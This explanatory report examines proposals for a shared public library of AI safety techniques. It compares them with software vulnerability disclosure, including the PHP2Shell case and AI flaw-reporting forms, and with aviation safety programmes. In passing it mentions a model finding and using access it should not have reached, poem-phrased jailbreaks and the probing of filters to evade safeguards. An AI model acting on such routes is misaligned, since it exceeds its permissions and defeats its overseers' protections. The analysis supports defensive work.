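# Public Libraries of AI Safety Techniques: Precedents and Open Questions

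## What a shared library of safety techniques would contain

A public library of AI safety techniques is a maintained collection of methods for making AI systems safer, which anyone can read and reuse. Companies that train AI models face many of the same problems, such as users trying to extract dangerous instructions and models sometimes behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Each company develops its own defences and may publish them in full, in outline or not at all. With a library, a developer could look for an existing defence before trying to invent one.

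Partial versions of such a library already exist. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of measures from published frameworks. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, builds and shares open models, tools and techniques for cyber defence, according to its *AI security has to be built in the open*.

### Terms

A *mitigation* is any technical or organisational measure meant to lower a risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces the examples in the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, which include cleaning a model's training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users.

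A *safety technique* is a mitigation described well enough for another developer to carry it out. For a pool fence, the description would need to go beyond "fence the pool" and give the height, the gap between the bars and the design of a self-closing latch, so that a neighbour could build from it.

A *safeguard* is a safety technique that blocks or detects misuse or unwanted behaviour in a deployed system (one already in use). At the pool, this would be an alarm that sounds when something falls into the water. In a chatbot, it might be a filter that checks incoming requests. Cleaning the training data can be a safety technique, but it isn't a safeguard because it happens before anyone uses the model.

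A *public library* is a maintained collection of safety techniques that anyone can read and reuse, like a free set of plans for pool fences, covers and alarms. Its maintainers have to correct the plans when a technique fails, for example if a child climbs the recommended fence. Each *entry* in the library gives the problem, the method, the evidence that it works and its known limits. The entry for the pool alarm would include trial results and a warning that strong wind sets it off.

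### Levels of detail

A developer can share a technique without sharing enough for anyone to use it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) observes that research groups often publish an algorithm's source code but withhold the settings that make it work well, or describe a project but leave out one crucial component. It sketches a scale of openness that runs from a vague description, through an outline of the program, to source code with trained models and tutorials.

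The same scale fits safeguards. Take a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons:

| Level | What the reader receives | What the reader must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Input filtering" | Everything except the idea |
| Description | A small second model scores each request and blocks those above a threshold | The design, the data, the threshold and the tests |
| Full recipe | Instructions for collecting examples, training the filter, setting the threshold and testing the result | Engineering work, data and computing power |
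| Working code | Programs that carry out the recipe | Data, computing power and changes to suit the product |
| Trained model or data | The finished filter, or the labelled examples for training one | Changes and tests to suit the product |

Only the last three levels reliably meet the definition of a safety technique. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's category lists give names such as "input/output filtering systems", and the examples in the EU code are short descriptions. Even a full recipe omits some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions do not convey. Code and tutorials convey some of it.

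Sharing more detail carries risks. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that sharing less raises the skill and computing power others need to recreate a capability, which hinders criminals but also slows research and obstructs legitimate users. They were discussing capabilities such as voice cloning, where the danger is that someone will copy the capability and misuse it. With a safeguard such as a filter, the main danger is that a reader who studies it may learn how to get past it, since a copied filter rarely hurts anyone.

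The right level of detail can also differ between parts of one entry. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends only high-level summaries of how staff use models internally, to protect proprietary workflows. But it favours telling outsiders how developers have stress-tested their mitigations, partly so that outside experts can spot weaknesses. A library could similarly publish a filter's test results but keep its training data private.

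### Incidents, vulnerabilities and company policies

An incident database records failures. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines an AI incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies on reports from the public and experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes how a language model then rates each incident for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. A developer can learn from these records what went wrong and how badly, but will not necessarily find a method for preventing it.

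A vulnerability list typically identifies a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm, the affected product and the fix. That format suits software flaws that a single patch can fix, but it suits AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, much less well. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that when a model finds and uses access it should not have reached, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. A library entry could still help, because a method can make a whole class of behaviour less likely without repairing any single flaw.

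Many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also publish safety policies describing how they will manage severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records that the number of companies with such frameworks has more than doubled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Amazon's framework in which the company commits to working with academic partners, funding research and publishing findings at safety conferences. People can use that passage to hold Amazon to its commitments, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to build a filter.

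Incident reports and library entries can overlap. The 2020 proposal by Brundage and colleagues allowed for incident reports that also explain what the organisation did to prevent a repeat. With enough detail and some evidence, that explanation would provide most of a library entry.

### The economic case

Economists call knowledge non-rival because one person's use of it does not leave less for others. Scott Stern, an economist at MIT, explains in Marketplace's *How Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer redefined economics* (2018) that only one of two people can eat an apple, but everyone can use calculus. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, credits Romer with pinpointing the role of this property in economic growth. A company that opens a second computer factory, for example, does not have to invent the computer again.

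A public good must also be non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts public goods with club goods, which are non-rival but open only to some, as a subscription journal is. A safety technique is excludable if it stays inside one company or circulates only among the members of an industry body. It becomes a public good when someone publishes it in a form that others can use.

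If developers keep techniques private, each has to discover them separately. Suppose *n* developers need the same technique and each would spend *d* working days discovering it, for a total of *nd*. If instead one developer discovers it and spends *w* days writing it up, and each of the others spends *a* days adopting it, the total is *d* + *w* + (*n* − 1)*a*. Sharing therefore saves (*n* − 1)(*d* − *a*) − *w* days. With six developers and invented figures of 100 days for discovery, 30 for the write-up and 20 for each adoption, the total falls from 600 days to 230. Sharing may also protect products sooner. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists less redundant work and faster adoption among the reasons for AI companies to exchange safety methods.

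Sharing a technique saves little work if adopting it takes nearly as much effort as discovering it. A more detailed entry takes longer to write but makes the technique easier to adopt, so the level of detail affects how much work the library saves as well as its security.

The argument so far concerns the companies' own budgets, and its last part concerns harm to everyone else, which depends on how the efforts of different developers combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished public goods whose supply depends on the smallest individual contribution from those whose supply depends on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a city's defences. If the enemy attacks a wall at its lowest point, the outcome depends on the least diligent builder, whereas one good builder is enough if the city has several walls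 and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each participant *i* chooses how much effort to make, pays *c*ᵢ per unit of effort and gains *v*ᵢ if the defence holds. In the weakest-link case, the probability that it holds depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Nobody gains by doing more than that minimum, so the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, determines how much effort everyone makes. When costs vary between participants, adding more participants makes the system less reliable, because the lowest ratio is usually lower in a larger group.

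Suppose *P* = 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the minimum effort. Each participant then wants to raise effort only until *P* reaches 1 − *c*/*v*. A careful developer with a *v*/*c* ratio of 20 would aim for 95 percent reliability and a careless one with a ratio of 2 would aim for 50 percent, so together they get 50 percent. Halving the careless developer's costs raises the result to 75 percent, while halving the careful developer's costs changes nothing. A library of ready-made techniques would lower the cost of effort, and in this model that matters most for the developer who would otherwise do least.

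It is uncertain how far AI fits the weakest-link model. The model is a fair description if one careless company's system could help someone start a pandemic, but less so when a chatbot gives bad advice to its own customers, since the harm falls mainly on them and the total is the sum of separate failures. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link model to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, and the best-shot model to breakthroughs such as new ways of making models robust. A library would connect the two, because one developer's discovery is enough to create an entry, but the benefit depends on the slowest developers adopting it.

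That combination could encourage free riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. If developers behave like the subjects of those experiments, they will be more willing to use the library than to contribute to it.

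### Three difficulties

The first thing to examine in any precedent is therefore how it got contributions. A contributor does all the work of writing an entry but gets only part of the benefit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists further deterrents to disclosure: loss of intellectual property, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the worry that competitors will not take the same risks. Felstead adds that fear of competition law may deter cooperation even where the law would permit it.

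An entry may not work on someone else's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concludes that current methods vary in effectiveness between deployment contexts and that sophisticated actors can circumvent them. A filter that performed well on one company's chatbot may miss attacks on another's, or block ordinary customers. An entry should at least state which model its authors tested, against which attacks and when. Otherwise the adopter has to repeat most of the work and loses nearly all of the saving calculated above.

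Finally, a public library is open to the people its safeguards are supposed to stop. This is an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information. A related problem is that some safety work also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capabilities. They think much alignment research, which aims to make models pursue what their makers intend, is harder to separate. A library might quickly fill with the first kind of work but contain little alignment research.

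### Early proposals, 2018 to 2024

The idea of organised sharing between AI developers predates today's chatbots. In a 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues asked whether trusted organisations could exchange sensitive research. Their model was the Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body through which companies tell one another about cyber attacks. Members would need good security and might have to accept inspections, and the group would release material more widely if it judged this harmless. This is a form of tiered access, in which readers get different amounts of detail depending on who they are and what they need. The report focused mainly on dangerous capabilities such as automated hacking, and left open how to choose members and whether they should share code, papers or informal notes.

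By 2020 the emphasis had moved to failures. Brundage and colleagues argued that companies have reason to report their successes but not their failures, because a company that discloses a failure bears the embarrassment while everyone benefits from the lessons. They proposed that a neutral third party collect incident reports under confidentiality agreements and remove identifying details, and that researchers search the database for patterns. They also urged developers to share tools and good practice for red teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. This recommendation is closer to a library of techniques than the incident database is.

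Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers give governments, other developers and independent experts a detailed account of their mitigations, covering alignment methods, misuse defences and monitoring, and including cases in which internal procedures had not worked. Only governments would receive details of how the models were trained. They conceded that it is hard to separate what should be shared widely from what should go only to governments, since an advanced alignment technique is both a mitigation and a capability.

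They proposed to address free riding through reciprocity, so that only developers that contribute information receive it. They also suggested that companies pay a deposit on joining and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. Reciprocity gives companies a reason to contribute by making the shared techniques a club good, but this excludes a careless developer that contributes nothing. According to the weakest-link argument, that developer most needs the techniques.

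Later arrangements have not settled the matter. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. Felstead notes that few details of how it works are public. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as still a proposal, would receive confidential reports and, where appropriate, publish defensive guidance that anyone could use.

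## How software vulnerabilities and their fixes are disclosed

Software makers and security researchers have exchanged confidential reports and published defensive guidance for decades. Most now follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker first and the public later, usually once a fix exists. The practice is a useful precedent for a library of AI safety techniques because a published fix is a defence anyone can install, and attackers also read the announcements.

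### From private report to public record

About 70 percent of websites whose server-side language is known run on PHP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. One of them, CVE-2026-109618, was in how PHP handled a request that ran out of memory. If memory ran out at a certain point, PHP left partly prepared data behind and later treated it as valid.

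In 2024, a developer fixing a different problem noticed the first signs of this flaw, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that someone could exploit it but found no way to do so. Members drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

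Calif, a security firm that was auditing PHP, sent the private report on 11 August 2026. Its researcher had found a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. Fixing the flaw then became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff.

After someone privately reports a vulnerability, they and the project's maintainers have to agree on when to disclose it. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to reply quickly, even when they have nothing substantial to say, and to promise only what they can deliver. GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, offers a private channel for such reports, but its form has no field for a disclosure date.

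The flaw also needs an identifier. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government money, authorises organisations around the world to assign them. The software's maker often assigns the identifier. A short public record describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and gives some links, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

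Before the release, maintainers send the fix under embargo to the companies that package the software for others. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that in this case Linux distributors and long-term support vendors received the patches early. People who share such material often label it under the Traffic Light Protocol, which Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. Material marked red is for named recipients only, amber is for an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, green is for a trusted community, and clear is for anyone. The protocol sets tiers of access but has no legal force.

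The PHP embargo held for weeks and then failed two days before the planned release. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the sequence in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin to circulate on forums and social media |
| 19:30 | The PHP project moves the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
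| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, sees the first scanning tool named after the bug |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, publishes ready-built copies of PHP that contain the fix |
| 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix to everyone |

The scanning began almost four hours before Chainguard's early release, so the release cannot have caused it. By 14:00, more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after the bug.

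Not everyone who spoke early was careless. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant who posted the identifiers on the forum Hacker News later apologised, explaining that a contact had said there was no embargo after hearing so from someone else. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying he had consulted several other researchers and had given the fix to the public as well as to customers. The security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the bugs were real.

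The PHP2Shell leak did little to help defenders. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to respond. People repeatedly suggested one setting as the remedy, and nobody mentioned the real stopgap.

The official advisory in the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) covers who is at risk, which versions contain the fix and how to update. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, coordinates many disclosures. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, it aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and whoever reported the vulnerability.

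Finally, analysts at the US standards institute NIST add a severity score out of 10, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products to the CVE record in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Companies use the list to check automatically whether they run a vulnerable version. This analysis took about two days for an earlier PHP flaw, which AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-7261 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) lists as published on 10 May and analysed by 12 May. NIST's analysts sometimes overrule the submitter. In one case listed in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026), the submitter rated the threat to confidentiality as low, but NIST rated it as high because the submission gave no reason to think the damage would be limited.

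### The dispute over disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions. Supporters of secrecy hold that a flaw known to a few people is less dangerous than one that any criminal can read about. Their case depends on how often a second person finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 vulnerabilities that their holders had kept secret and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile each year, a rate at which most would stay secret for years.

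Supporters of full disclosure want the details of a vulnerability published immediately. In the 1990s, many of them posted flaws to the Bugtraq mailing list after finding that companies ignored private reports or took months to act on them. They argue that publication shames the vendor into action and lets users protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the affected feature. They add that attackers may already know about the flaw.

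Under coordinated disclosure, the finder usually withholds the details from the public for a fixed period. CERT, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a default of 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team chose 90. The deadline preserves some of the pressure of full disclosure, since the vendor knows that the details will come out whether or not it has a fix ready.

PHP2Shell supports parts of each position. The security team knew of the underlying problem for two years and made it the top priority only when outsiders demonstrated an attack, which is the behaviour advocates of full disclosure complain about. The case also weakens the argument for secrecy, because two organisations reported the same root cause on the same day. AI tools helped with the discovery, and if many researchers use similar models to search the same code, the rate of rediscovery may now be well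 above RAND's estimate. Attackers may have learned of the flaw soon after the researchers did. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, three days before the leak, although it is unclear how the attacker knew of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

Embargoes also let some companies learn of a flaw before others. Before the Heartbleed flaw was announced in 2014, a few companies received early notice and then advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributors had no fix ready. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* argues that a company that uses early access for marketing gains brief publicity but harms every customer outside the group given notice. Akamai is itself a security vendor with early access to such information, so it has an interest in preserving the embargo system, but the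 complaint applies to its own industry.

### What the disclosure studies measured

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) tests whether publicly disclosing a vulnerability makes vendors patch it faster. It combines records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate the chance that a vendor with no patch yet would release one at any given moment. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source vendors, and vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

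In an earlier paper, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied how disclosure affects attackers. They counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up to be attacked. On average, flaws that were public and patched drew more attacks than flaws that were either secret or public but unpatched. A patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, though they gradually rose again later.

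In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that researchers had published in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Attackers used the fully disclosed flaws sooner and against a larger share of possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change.

Both sides of the dispute therefore have some support, since publication makes both vendors and attackers act sooner. The studies do not settle which effect is larger, because they measure patching speed and attack counts, not damage. They are also observational, and researchers may publish in full because a vendor is slow or because attacks have already begun, either of which would distort the comparison. The data are old, and Hackaday reports that AI tools have since cut the time between the release of details and a working attack to hours,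 so defenders have less time to use the information than they did then.

### A published fix also reveals the flaw

A fix changes the vulnerable part of a program, so anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them and infer what was wrong. The comparison is especially easy with open-source software because the source code is public. Fastly's *PHP2Shell: Why Coordinated Disclosure Matters* describes this as a well-established method that attackers routinely apply within hours of a release.

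Filters can leak information in a similar way. A web firewall sits in front of a site and blocks suspicious requests, and its operator can add a rule for a new flaw before the site's owner has patched anything. But outsiders can work out what the rule blocks by sending test requests and seeing which ones get through. Fastly therefore argues that companies should not deploy a visible rule before the agreed date. According to Hackaday's summary, Akamai advises releasing detection rules first and publishing the analysis later. Both companies sell this kind of protection, and neither offers figures on how often attackers have learned of a flaw from a rule. The same question applies to AI safeguards, many of which are also filters that anyone can probe.

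Attackers learn about a vulnerability on release day along with users, which endangers anyone who has not yet updated. Cloudflare, another company that filters web traffic, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince. The total later reached millions. Some of this traffic was benign. About a third of the 250,000 requests that Fastly stored came from self-described defensive checking tools.

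Many sites could not update quickly. Nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The hosting company OVHcloud reports in *php2shell* that it offers fifteen versions of PHP and that its engineers had to write their own fix for the eight that received no official one. Even owners who had patched their sites struggled to confirm it. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro in *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that version numbers were unreliable and that external scans produced both false positives and false negatives.

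About three weeks after the release, ITPro found reports of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attacking a live site turned out to be harder than demonstrating the attack. This suggests that attack attempts are a poor measure of harm, although earlier break-ins may still come to light. Delay has been more clearly harmful with other flaws. Cisco published an advisory about a flaw in its Expressway product on the same day as the PHP release, and by 20 November CISA had listed the flaw among those under active attack, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks* reports. In the first known case, the attackers took over four devices and began preparing to move deeper into the victim's network.

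### Dependence on a few funders

The system depends on a small amount of paid work. Tom's Hardware reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI has made reports easy to produce, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

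The shared infrastructure has been just as fragile. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment, and several members of the programme's board announced a separate foundation meant to reduce the programme's dependence on a single government. NIST had sharply cut back its analysis of records in the NVD in February 2024, and thousands of new records accumulated without severity scores or product lists. In March 2025 NIST reported that submissions had risen by 32 percent in 2024 and that the backlog was still growing.

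The CVE programme has continued past that extension, and the PHP record from May 2026 shows that NIST analyses at least some flaws within days. CISA now adds its own assessments to CVE records. A library of safety techniques would face a similar problem, because contributors may write entries for free but somebody has to pay for checking and updating them.

### Gold Eagle

The US government responded to the flood of AI-generated reports with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026. It follows from an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the bodies implementing it. Under the voluntary program, they are meant to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and distribute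 patches in order of urgency.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that, at launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. CISA and the Treasury later put into service a narrower version than the one announced. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure.

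Removing duplicates would help a team like PHP's, which received reports of the same root cause from two organisations on one day, but someone would still have to write the patch. Testing with Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly uncovered 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in a month, and security executives quoted in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* worry that a clearinghouse will just pass on a longer queue of flaws to fix. One of them, Tyler Fordham of Dark Wolf, also warns that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract foreign intelligence services. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

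Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. When Gold Eagle began, the main US legal protections for sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider liability and confidentiality before joining.

### Whether the system suits AI

The existing system can handle ordinary software flaws in AI products. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had an insecure default setting that could let an attacker run commands. The record from GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists every version before 2026.4.15 as affected and 2026.4.15 as safe. An owner who reads the record only needs to update the software to fix the problem.

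AI models can rarely be divided into affected and safe versions as neatly as software can. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when a user phrases the request as a poem. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests more often or add a filter, but either measure is likely to lower the failure rate without eliminating it. Because a slightly different poem may still succeed, and the failure rate can change with the next version of the model, a CVE record would have no safe version to list.

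In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined how much developers of AI projects use the CVE system. They collected about 2.2 million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They trained a small language model to recognise posts about security, because a keyword search would have missed most of them. The model found 312,868 such posts, of which only 320, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE identifier.

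The figure exaggerates the gap. In a sample the researchers read, 13.3 percent of the posts were not about security. Their definition was also broad. The most common category in the cleaned sample was incompatible software, such as a crash caused by the wrong file type, which would seldom merit a CVE identifier. Several posts may also concern the same flaw. Still, informal discussion can be valuable. When attackers planted hidden cryptocurrency miners in the popular Ultralytics package, users noticed the discrepancy on GitHub, diagnosed it together and shared ways to limit the damage.

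The more telling result comes from 753 posts that the researchers read closely, noting every issue and every proposed solution:

| Subject | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The rows do not match up exactly, because a problem of one kind sometimes has a solution of another kind. For example, developers who discussed doctored images that deceive a model proposed a conventional software check on the inputs. But solutions were clearly scarcest for models and data, and many of those proposed were workarounds such as rewording the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues note that academics have published defences for several of these problems but that nobody has turned them into tools that practitioners can easily use. A library of safety techniques could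 help to do this.

Patching could be easier for some AI systems than for PHP. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for all its users at once, without waiting for millions of site owners to act. An open-weight model is harder to patch because anyone can download and modify its trained parameters. Its developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have, and some of those people will prefer the old one.

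Coordination between companies is harder. The PHP project knew which distributors needed its patch, and they had good reason to want it. A prompt that defeats one chatbot may also defeat its rivals, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers pass reports of such flaws to competitors. A researcher who wants every affected company to know has to contact each one separately.

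Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields, and the longest, for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed or which one applied to their discovery.

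FLARE-AI is a proposed single open-source form that accepts any flaw, including behaviour that violates a developer's policy without any break-in. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that apply, of which as few as six are compulsory. The reporter can download the result or send it in a standard machine-readable format to any selection of developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally by default, which avoids part of the risk that Fordham sees in Gold Eagle.

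The FLARE-AI form makes it easier to report a problem to several companies, but it cannot require any of them to respond or share a fix. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tested early prototypes on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes.

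## How airlines and car makers share safety methods

In US aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports of safety problems. A separate organisation, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), selects methods for preventing accidents and asks the industry to adopt them. CAST is the closer precedent for a library of safety techniques, but it depends partly on what people are willing to report.

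### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, investigators found that another airline's pilots had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. This was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines. *Secret is safe*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, identifies the airline as United and says it had reported the incident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, said it didn't know what to do with the information.

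The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and soon handed the reports over to the space agency NASA. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that NASA could keep reporters anonymous, so more people would report. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gives a pilot who has made a mistake good reason to keep quiet. NASA has no such power. The FAA still pays for the system, which accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff.

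According to a NASA briefing (2021), reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to discipline anyone. If the FAA learns of a reported violation some other way, it waives the penalty under certain conditions, including that the violation was inadvertent and that the reporter has not been found guilty of another in the past five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those to the relevant agency with the reporter's name attached.

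NASA removes identifying details from all other reports. According to Boldmethod, a pilot-training company, NASA finishes by sending the top strip of the form back to the reporter as proof of filing, then destroying the original. In the published version, "Airport ZZZ" replaces the airport's name. After NASA destroys the original, nobody can force it to reveal who wrote the report, but researchers can't ask the reporter questions either.

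The system had received over 1.3 million reports by May 2017, according to NASA (2017). That total is a poor guide to how dangerous flying is because, as AOPA notes, some people file out of concern for safety and others to gain immunity. The reports are most useful for showing that a problem exists, and someone else has to decide what to do about it.

### Choosing safety enhancements

CAST formed in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines had killed 841 people in 30 months. A White House commission had just called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the effort, describes in detail how the team works in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST's members include manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies. Each sends a senior official who can commit the organisation to act.

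For each type of accident, CAST first appointed an analysis team. The team used detailed accident reports to write out the sequence of events in each accident, and marked every point where someone did something wrong or failed to do something they should have. It then listed possible interventions for each problem and scored how well each intervention would have worked.

A separate implementation team asked whether each intervention was technically possible, affordable, practical in daily operations, achievable in time, possible without lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public. The survivors became *safety enhancements*, each with a plan stating who would do what, by when and at what cost. The teams combined related ideas and dropped weak ones:

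| Problem | Possible interventions | Resulting projects |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a working aircraft into the ground | 106 | 8 |
| Approach and landing | 192 | 5 |
| Turbulence | 30 | 4 |
| Collisions and near-collisions on runways | 22 | 7 |

A permanent group of analysts then ranked the projects across all types of accident. They weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much of its risk a project would have removed. In simplified form, if accident *i* has severity *s*ᵢ and the project would have removed a share *e*ᵢ of its risk, the project would have removed Σ*s*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ*s*ᵢ of the total risk.

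Suppose that one accident killed everyone on board, a second killed half and a third killed a tenth, giving them severities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. An enhancement that would remove 60 percent of the risk of the first accident, 20 percent of the second and none of the third scores 0.7 / 1.6, or about 44 percent. If airlines adopt it on only half their flights, the score drops to about 22 percent. CAST therefore needs to know how widely airlines have adopted each enhancement as well as how much risk it removes.

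The ranking also let CAST leave out expensive proposals that would have added little safety. CAST estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and reduce the cost of accidents by more than $670 million a year. The savings estimate depends on CAST's own effectiveness scores being about right.

### A worked example: terrain warnings

Pilots sometimes fly an aircraft that is working normally into the ground or water, usually because they have lost track of where they are. Aviation experts call this controlled flight into terrain. In 2000 it was the leading cause of fatal accidents to large airliners worldwide, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by the US Congress's auditors.

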